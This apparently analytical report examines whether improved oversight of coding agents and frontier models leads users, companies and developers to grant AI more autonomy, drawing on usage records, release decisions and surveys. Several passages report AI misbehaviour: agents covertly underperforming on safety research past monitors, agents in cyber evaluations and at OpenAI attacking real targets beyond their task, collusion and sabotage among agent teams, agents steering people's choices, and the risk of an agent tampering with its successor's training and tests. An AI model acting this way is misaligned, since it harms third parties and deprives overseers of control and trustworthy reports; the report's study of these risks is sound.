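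That advice works only if somebody decides which work is high-stakes and keeps it out of auto mode. Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, told InfoQ that most companies' governance documents still name a human as the approver. These companies may believe that their staff check every action when a model now does so by default. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how many users of its reviewer had previously used bypass or Full Access mode, approved actions carelessly, or approved them carefully, so the companies' figures don't show how much safer their users are overall.

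## Usage records of how much autonomy people grant

Some companies that make coding agents have published records of how people use them. Most of these records begin before March 2026, when Anthropic released its automated reviewer, so they help separate the effect of better oversight from whatever was already leading people to give agents more freedom.

The most detailed record is Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code and the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and measure how long the agent ran, how often people let it act without approval and how often they interrupted it. Anthropic knew less about API use because it could not link separate requests into sessions, so it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message,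 and had Claude judge them from the surrounding conversation.

### How long agents run

In the study, a turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

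Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. But if the end of those projects explains the fall, the projects probably also explain part of the rise.

Two outside sets of usage records show similar patterns. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses data from companies whose developers work with Claude Code.

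| Record of Claude Code use | Period | Median turn | Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | January to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

Jellyfish's figure is higher partly because it includes time when the agent is idle. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Long turns also accomplish less than their length suggests. The longest 0.1% produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as ordinary turns, but lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn.

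Turn length can also understate autonomy, because turns can get shorter while agents do more. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, as does an agent that divides the work among several helpers. Turn length doesn't measure which systems the agent could access, either.

Counting agents and their working hours avoids some of these problems. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same months, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once in the week studied, while 29% of OpenAI staff ran five or more at some point. An OpenAI employee at the 99th percentile had agents working for a combined 71 hours a day.

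### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic found that automatic approval rises with experience, from about 20% of sessions to over 40%, but it looked only at people who joined after 19 September 2025. A user had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time of the study. People who use the tool that heavily may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the beginning, so the increase does not prove that experience made users more willing to do so.

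Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic infers that instead of approving each action, these users oversee the agent by watching what it does and stepping in when necessary.

Interruptions are good evidence that people care how the work is going, but weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to correct Claude or give it missing technical context (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's five listed reasons do not include stopping a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have done that. The rates of interruption and automatic approval are also averages over many users, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who approve everything automatically.

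People seem to pay most attention to plans. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended when the agent presented a finished plan, although presenting plans accounts for only 0.1% of its tool calls. This fits Anthropic's finding that users accept 61% of plans but 97% of permission prompts. The 97% figure therefore understates the control of someone who examines the plan and then approves every step. But examining the plan does little to protect against an agent that oversteps while carrying out a sensible one.

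Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt from a user who seemed expert in the task led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with 5 for a novice. Expertise may therefore lead to more autonomy even when oversight stays the same.

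### Could agents handle more autonomy?

Anthropic concludes from the February study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. If it is right, people have plenty of room to grant more autonomy when oversight improves.

Its first argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly, which implies that existing models could already run for longer. Jellyfish Research found a less smooth pattern. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. The new model did lead to longer runs, but only for a while, perhaps because the keenest users tried it first or people were testing what it could do.

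Anthropic also compares its usage data with an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that these numbers measure different things. An agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, in which case there would be no gap between what the model can do and what people let it do. A model that fails half the time also may not be ready to work alone.

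The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that at least some of the earlier interventions had been unnecessary. But task success doesn't measure safety, since an agent may finish the job and also delete something it should have left alone.

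### How much harm the actions could do

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of calls seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But some of Anthropic's customers may review their agents' work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the sample, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

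People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where the agent has more opportunities to go wrong. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who grant more independence.

Anthropic also had Claude score actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Few groups scored high on both. For example, retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency independently scored 2.2 and 7.7. The risk score for trading seems too low if the money was real, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades took place. It also believes many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

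The tools people install for their agents suggest that the agents' reach is growing. Stein found that tools for taking action made up 36% of published tools but 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those for controlling a browser, made up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, because editing a file counts as an action and is usually easy to undo. Stein could match only about a fifth of the tool packages to download figures.

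Agents are also doing more work on live systems. In Anthropic's later study of Claude Code, the share of sessions spent deploying, configuring or monitoring software rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated amount that the average task would cost on a freelance marketplace rose by 27%.

People bring more consequential work to Claude than the tool calls indicate. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a study by Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, which found that over half of conversations involved delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo. This was most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. They usually still have to act on the advice themselves, so the stakes can be high even if the AI takes no irreversible action.

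### Rules that let commands through

According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. For 5% of users, the rule covered every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can run other commands. Also, 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

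People also refused fewer of the remaining requests. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% when it launched auto mode in March and 97% in August. Better models may have proposed fewer bad actions. But rules remove routine requests and leave the unusual ones, which should have made refusals more common, so people may also have been reading less carefully.

In January, before auto mode existed, the security company UpGuard (2026) examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public repositories. Of these, 14.5% allowed the agent to run any Python program, 22.2% allowed it to delete files, and only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding any action. UpGuard notes that Claude Code offers to add a rule when a user keeps approving similar actions, and that the rule may allow far more than the user has approved. Some of the growth in permissions may therefore come from users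 accepting these suggestions.

UpGuard seems to have overstated one danger when it warned that 29% of the files allowed the search command "find", which can be used to run other commands. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, also assumed at first that allowing "find" approved its dangerous forms, then learned from Claude Code's documentation that it does not.

Kapner and colleagues scanned 2,660 public agent setups in September and found broad permission to run commands in only 2.5% of them, or 12.6% of those with the relevant kind of settings. Anthropic's figure is much higher, but the two are compatible because the scan covered configurations that people share with a project, while Anthropic looked at what its users had on their own machines. People may well be more careful with settings that others will use.

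### Why people granted more autonomy

Auto mode came too late to explain the longer turns of late 2025, the permissive rules that UpGuard found in January or the shift towards tools that take actions. Claude Code's sandbox may have contributed to these changes, but none of these records separates its users from non-users.

The rules suggest that friction is one cause. They remove prompts without adding any other check, so people who wrote them accepted less oversight in return for fewer interruptions. Familiarity probably matters too, though it is hard to separate from fatigue with the prompts. Trust in better models may also have contributed.

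These causes could have continued after March while better oversight added to them. If so, autonomy should have grown faster once the reviewers were introduced. But Baumann and colleagues found that how often people interrupted Claude Code (about 4.5% of turns) and how often they corrected its work afterwards both stayed fairly stable from January to September, a period that includes auto mode's launch and the August default.

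Delegation grew in the dataset. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code kept by the developer rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. But the number of repositories more than tripled between the April and September releases, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the growth may partly reflect a change in the mix of developers and agents.

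The Codex data offer a rough test of whether autonomy rises more where oversight improves more. OpenAI released Auto-review in late April, and its own staff adopted it quickly. Between 7 April and mid-June, daily running time at the 99th percentile grew by 88% among OpenAI staff. Johnston and colleagues report smaller increases outside the company over the period they studied, about 50% for individual users and 25% for organisations. This is the pattern to expect if Auto-review increased autonomy. However, OpenAI staff also have unlimited use of Codex and share techniques, which could also explain the difference. Running time also doesn't show whether a person approved the actions.

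None of these records follows users through a period when oversight got worse, so they cannot reveal whether people would take autonomy back.

### What data from the default change could add

Anthropic's figures on settings date from June 2026, two months before the default changed. Comparable figures from after the change would be much more informative if Anthropic grouped users by how they had worked before it.

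Users who already had broad rules are especially useful for separating the effect of oversight from that of convenience. Because auto mode overrides those rules, these users gained oversight but were spared relatively few prompts. If they then gave their agents more work, convenience would be an unlikely explanation. Users without broad rules gained oversight and lost most of their prompts at the same time, so the two effects are harder to separate. Enterprise customers kept the old default until late September, so their usage would provide an estimate of how much use was growing anyway.

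Suppose that over those six weeks agent actions per user rose by 10% among Enterprise customers, 20% among other users with broad rules and 30% among those without. After allowing for general growth, the default would have raised use by about 9% among people with broad rules (1.20/1.10) and 18% among people without them (1.30/1.10). The 9% would estimate the response to the reviewer itself, and most of the rest of the 18% would come from having fewer interruptions.

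The estimate would still be imperfect, because the lower price and auto mode's instruction to ask fewer questions could also have increased use. Some users may not have noticed that they had a reviewer, so a short survey would help interpret the result.

The comparison could run longer than six weeks if some companies updated late. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the default changed for the remaining plans in version 2.1.283, so a company kept the old default until it installed that version. Companies that delay updates may be more cautious in other ways, so Anthropic would need to compare each company with its own earlier use.

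Nearly half of command-line users were already letting almost any shell command run, so they could expand an agent's role mainly by giving it more work and access. Anthropic would need to measure both, along with how many people returned to manual approval. People who returned wanted more control, but others may have stayed in auto mode only because they never changed the setting.

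## What AI developers decide about their own models

Before releasing a model to users, who can then loosen its settings, a developer decides who may use it, which safeguards it comes with and how much it may do inside the company. These decisions can be easier to interpret than usage records because companies sometimes publish their reasons. If a company names a safeguard as its reason, it has stated the link between oversight and permission. Otherwise we have to infer the link, usually from the order of events.

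### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names, Fable and Mythos, which it describes as the same model with different levels of safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos, whose safeguards allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only through trusted access programmes. Anthropic says it can offer Fable to all users because of the model's protections against misuse (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Organisations that want Mythos have to apply and pass a verification check.

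Both versions use the same underlying model, so a difference in capability can't explain why only one is open to everyone. This makes the case clearer evidence than most before-and-after comparisons, although Anthropic has a commercial reason to conclude that its safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with what it called ASL-3 measures. These were meant to make the model harder to steal and harder to use for developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them but could not rule this out.

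Filters against misuse serve a different purpose from the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex. A filter that blocks requests for malware doesn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong database while working for an honest user. But if filters lead a developer to release a model to more people, more people can run agents on it, which can increase exposure to agents' own mistakes.

The more widely a model is released, the larger the share of attacks its filter also has to stop. Suppose a restricted version has no filter, and general release would give access to 500 times as many would-be attackers. The general version's filter would have to stop 99.8% of their attempts just to keep the number of successful attacks the same.

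The table lists Anthropic's main decisions of this kind in 2026, including some in which weak safeguards held a model back.

| Decision | Safeguard involved | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Release Fable 5.2 to all users | Filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology | Stated |
| Give selected organisations Mythos 5.2 | Verification of each organisation | Stated |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Misuse filters that fell short of the company's standard | Stated |
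| Limit staff use of a frontier model | Unfinished work on testing, monitoring and controls | Stated |
| Start training the next model at least six weeks late | Security and alignment work | Stated |
| Wait 14 days before using new models for capabilities research | Extra time to study each model | Stated |
| Expand a team from dozens of agents to 1,000 | "Layered safety controls" | Inferred |
| Let Claude lead 26% of AI research and development, up from under 1% | Automated monitoring of agents | Inferred |

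### Models held back

In late November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry should slow down enough to develop AI safely, and said that Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. The stated reason was that its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

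The pause lasts until the filters improve, so Anthropic has in effect announced that better safeguards will lead to wider release. The required standard seems to rise with a model's capability, since the company released Fable 5.2 to everyone that same month. In Trammell's model, safety work leads a developer to take more risk only if the developer was holding back, as Anthropic says it is.

Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. This case more closely resembles users deciding what permissions to give agents, because the safeguards included monitoring what the model does as well as protecting against malicious users.

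In a separate decision, Anthropic delayed the start of its next main training run by six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said he could delay it further if he was not satisfied by then. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

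Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, but far from all. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, is less optimistic in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He estimates that a six-week delay in training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, less than a tenth of the delay, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

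Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. A waiting period gives researchers time to find problems but does not by itself require them to fix any. The pause on general release is stricter in this respect, because it ends only when the filters are good enough.

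| Measure, by Lifland's median estimates | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates assume that the wait applies to each new model throughout a period of rapid progress, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. A short wait can have more effect than one long delay in training because the company has to repeat it for each model, and each delayed model would have helped to build the next.

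OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a more direct link between monitoring and capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal. Each company would adopt limits based partly on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and would not cross a limit until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in this measure. It leaves out the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make its agents considerably more capable while staying below a limit.

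### How much of the research agents now do

While Anthropic was holding some models back, it was giving agents much more of its own research to do. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research describe how AI companies are handing over AI research, its review and the decisions about it to AI systems. They expect companies to complete the handoff, leaving no person involved, unless something stops them.

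Companies have gone furthest in handing over the work itself. Many of the figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised, corrected and approved the results. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas that Anthropic measured.

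AI also does nearly all the monitoring. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most one in a million. They infer that at OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 coding sessions went to a person for review.

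Such limited human review need not be dangerous if most transcripts are harmless and the monitors flag the right ones. But the companies have published little evidence about how well their human reviewers perform. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the steps in which AI summarises flagged transcripts and people review them, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

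Human review could not have kept up with this growth. If reading a transcript took one minute, 50 million a week would need nearly 21,000 full-time reviewers. In practice, overseeing this many agents therefore requires automated monitoring. This does not show that Anthropic runs so many because it can monitor them, since a company could also run them without monitoring.

Pistillo and colleagues attribute the growth to speed and competition. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. In a 100-minute session with 80 minutes of waiting, halving the wait cuts the total to 60 minutes, which makes the session about 1.7 times as fast. Removing the rest of the wait cuts the total to 20 minutes, which triples the speed again. Each automated step therefore increases the relative gain from automating the next. The gain is smaller if people use the waiting time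 to run other sessions.

People have kept the most control over decisions. For example, senior staff still decide whether to deploy a model, although agents increasingly choose which experiments to run. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones. Formal approval may mean little if people adopt whatever the agent recommends. In a trial by Anthropic researchers, participants' agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. The extent of the agents' influence depends on how often participants would have chosen it anyway.

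Pistillo and colleagues worry most that a company could unknowingly give this work to an agent with goals its developers did not intend. The agent could interfere with its successor's training and with the tests meant to detect the interference. The successor might then have the same flaw but be more capable and have even more control over research.

They propose that companies report the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both monitors and people, and how long people take to fix the problems monitors find. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewing 50 a week would take nearly two years, though the company could presumably work faster in an emergency. They also want each company to list the decisions it will never delegate to an agent.

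Outsiders can check only some of what the companies report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the assessment also omitted a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety.

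### Do people understand what they approve?

Someone who approves an agent's work may no longer know what it contains. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks, but they fit the view of Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who sees Anthropic moving towards a stage where Claude starts most of the agents and people monitor by exception.

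Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible still understand the work. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the team behind it. The team would have to explain the design and what the code does without help from AI. It would not have to explain the resulting model's behavior any better than the industry generally can.

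If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that work until it had corrected the problem, and the company could not release anything that depended on the work in the meantime. After repeated failures, a unit would lose its authority to release models and have to withdraw affected releases. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish measures of how much research AI does, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither has proposed a level at which those measures would trigger limits.

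A team that passes an audit could still miss subtle sabotage, and auditors would examine only a sample of the work. Even so, the threat of an audit might make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and relied less on automation. They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew. Reviewers inside AI companies may behave differently, but they also have a growing amount of code to review.

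### From dozens of agents to 1,000

Anthropic has also enlarged its teams of agents. In September 2026, it published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a new team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 30 hours using general tools, a shared database and "layered safety controls".

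Anthropic had reason to be careful, because its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. The company may have designed the controls in response and then felt able to run a larger team. But the larger team also used a newer model, so we cannot tell how much of the expansion was due to the controls.

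A formal proof is also unusually well suited to a large team of agents. A computer can check the result, so nobody has to trust the agents to know that the proof is correct. The check does not cover how the agents used their tools and computing power, and most company work has no equivalent check. So the success of 1,000 agents on a proof is weak evidence that a company could safely give 1,000 agents access to its customers' systems.

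### When monitoring gets worse

If developers grant permissions because oversight is good, they should withdraw some when oversight gets worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had anticipated in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its monitors had missed most cases in which a model did worse work on safety research without saying so.

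No developer appears to have announced that it has withdrawn a permission because of either finding. AISI published its results only on 2 December, so developers have had almost no time to respond, but OpenAI has known about the finding on its own monitors for at least a month. Companies may have restricted agents without saying so publicly, since they disclose such restrictions voluntarily and irregularly.

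The clearest case of permissions being withdrawn comes from AISI, which tests models but does not develop them for sale. In August, it reported that agents in a cybersecurity test had used their internet access to act against real people, beyond what the task allowed, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, after adding real-time monitoring, tightening internet access and reassessing how it designs the tests. The agents were thus allowed to run again after oversight improved, but with more limited internet access than before.

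An incident prompted that withdrawal, and an incident also influenced Amodei's first call to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) based that call on AI's growing role in building better AI and on an incident in which a group of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Visible harm may therefore be more likely than a gradual decline in test results to persuade developers to hold back.

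Anthropic's limit on internal use of a new model is the closest a developer has come to restricting agents because of inadequate monitoring. But the company was withholding a permission it had not yet fully granted, which is much easier than taking one away. Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, so broadly withdrawing its permissions would halt much of the company's work.

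Weaker human oversight could even lead to more autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that if people take too long to review flagged activity, companies may let AI agents respond directly, for example by stopping a job or cutting off another agent's access. That might contain an incident faster, but it would also give AI more authority.

### Is it safe to keep expanding?

Developers argue that more capable agents bring large benefits, including better safety tools. Amodei expects AI to greatly speed up progress in medicine and science. He also thinks carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build and govern their models, and that a leading company can pressure its rivals to adopt better practices. He rejects a complete halt to AI development partly because he does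 not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Agents could also help with the research needed to make their successors safe. If so, restricting them would slow safety work along with everything else. OpenAI's finding weakens this argument, because a company that gives more safety research to agents needs to know when they are doing it badly. The argument still applies to the research whose results people can check independently, since a company could give agents only that part of the work.

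The critics doubt that care and a modest slowdown are enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate and argues that its pursuit of more powerful AI encourages other companies to race too. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement to slow down.

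Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. Letting companies expand as their safeguards improve could be reasonable if Amodei is right. But if Lifland is right, companies could meet one safety milestone after another and still be far from ready for the systems those milestones allow them to build.

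Amodei favours blocking more capable models unless safety and security improve with them. Given the current state of risk assessment, Lifland expects disputes over which models are safe enough, and therefore prefers, for now, to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Under a fixed cap, a company could not use better monitoring to justify more computing power, but it could still give its existing agents more permissions.

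## Company surveys, adoption accounts and incidents

Most companies that use agents did not build them, so they set permissions knowing much less about the model than Anthropic or OpenAI does. Surveys suggest that these companies have widened permissions quickly, often before they could check what their agents were doing. If so, better oversight can't fully explain the wider permissions. But the surveys seldom cover why a company gave its agents more freedom, and most of them come from companies that sell security products.

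### What the 70% figure measures

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations have handed AI some decisions and actions that needed a person's approval a year earlier, while 49% can see and audit everything an agent does. Both figures come from Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Illumio concludes that companies should strictly limit what agents can reach, and it sells software for a similar purpose, limiting how far an intruder can spread through a network.

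A company could count towards the 70% after handing over a single minor decision. Fewer respondents were comfortable with giving AI particular tasks. In *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026), 32% would let AI run security investigations without human review, 29% would let it deploy code changes unsupervised and 26% would let it grant or revoke access. Darktrace, another security company, found that only 14% of security professionals let AI act independently in their security operations, while 70% require human approval. The share who let AI act independently was higher among executives, at 18%, so surveys of senior staff may overstate how much autonomy agents have.

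The two headline averages, 70% of companies delegating to agents and 49% able to audit them fully, don't show whether companies with better auditing delegate more. If every company with full auditing delegates, the remaining 21 percentage points must come from the 51% without it, so 41% of that group delegates. If instead every company without full auditing delegates, only 39% of the others do. Both cases fit the averages, which establish only that at least 21% of companies delegate without full auditing.

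Lagonsin breaks down its results only by companies' appetite for risk. Of the 56% of companies that accept more cyber risk than a year ago, 47% allow autonomous AI actions in production. Lagonsin gives no matching figure for the other companies, so we can't tell whether risk appetite makes a difference.

In the survey, 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. In those companies, the safeguards can't have prompted the original deployment, though they may have prompted later expansions. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, says safeguards lag because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. He told Zorz that companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely reach that point.

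### Confidence without checking

Better oversight can lead to broader permissions only if it changes what people believe, and many companies already believe they have their agents under control. In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could audit every action. Rubrik, a data security company, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders and found that only 23% reported full visibility into their agents. According to IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen*, Rubrik's researchers consider even that figure too high.

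Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents, and the research firm EMA found that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% restricted agents to the access their work required. At least 61% were therefore confident without enforcing the restriction. The companies that don't enforce it give their agents broad standing permissions, so better monitoring could lead them to grant little additional access. Some might even take access away if monitoring showed them what their agents were doing with it.

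### Companies that hold back

Other surveys find more restraint. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 90% of companies want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years. But 77% hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without a person's approval, and 51% lack enough oversight of how well and how reliably their agents perform. Pogorelec points out that companies without enough oversight have good reason to require a person's approval. That suggests better oversight would lead some companies to drop the requirement, but the published figures don't show whether companies that lack oversight hesitate more than the others.

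Strike48's *2026 State of Agentic Security* (2026) describes a similar gap among 100 security leaders. Although 84% agreed that agents should do the most basic security work, only 22% were ready to automate it. Strike48, a security vendor, attributes the gap to distrust, made worse by poor visibility into data. If it is right, these leaders have a lot of caution to relax, and Trammell's model predicts compensation in that situation.

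A larger survey comes closer to connecting the demand for autonomy with the demand for oversight. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 87% wanted faster authorisation for AI projects, and 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Among those who wanted faster authorisation, 91% wanted better control, compared with roughly 60% of those who did not ask for faster authorisation, as calculated from the reported figures ((0.87 − 0.87 × 0.91) / 0.13).

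People who want AI projects approved faster are more likely to want better oversight too. They may expect better controls to make approvals easier. However, some people agree with most statements in a survey, which would produce the same pattern. The pattern also doesn't show what a company does once it gets either faster approvals or better oversight.

### How practitioners decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use agents how they respond to permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The table shows what made those respondents more likely to approve a request.

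| Condition | Share more likely to grant permission |
|---|---|
| The agent only reads | 98.1% |
| The agent runs in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| The access has clear bounds | 81.3% |
| The respondent trusts the tool or vendor | 57.0% |
| Safeguards constrain risky actions | 55.1% |

This is direct, though self-reported, evidence that safety measures lead people to permit more. Limits on what an agent can access seem to persuade more people than safeguards on what it does with that access. If that holds more widely, improving a sandbox should lead more people to permit more than improving a monitor would. But respondents ticked items on a list, so we know how many people each condition influences but not how much more they would allow.

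One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools so that they wouldn't need constant attention. Three interviewees already pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment. In both cases, a better boundary replaces some of the person's own checking. This is crowding out, which Trammell distinguishes from risk compensation.

Whether an action can be undone also affects what people allow. One interviewee relies on backups and version history to recover from an agent's mistakes, but still prefers to delete files personally. An agent once asked the same interviewee for permission to delete the computer's entire C drive. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should state whether the user can undo an action and how. This would help people judge requests and would probably lead them to approve more of the reversible ones.

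Most respondents seem unwilling to grant agents some permissions, however good the oversight is. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% ruled out email or other personal information, and 56% ruled out administrator rights. Refusing is easier in a survey than at work, where an employer may already have connected the agent to such data.

People also give agents more freedom for reasons unrelated to safety. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the code, and shipping it once it worked in a test. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want. A tool that learned from this person's approvals would treat time pressure as trust in the agent.

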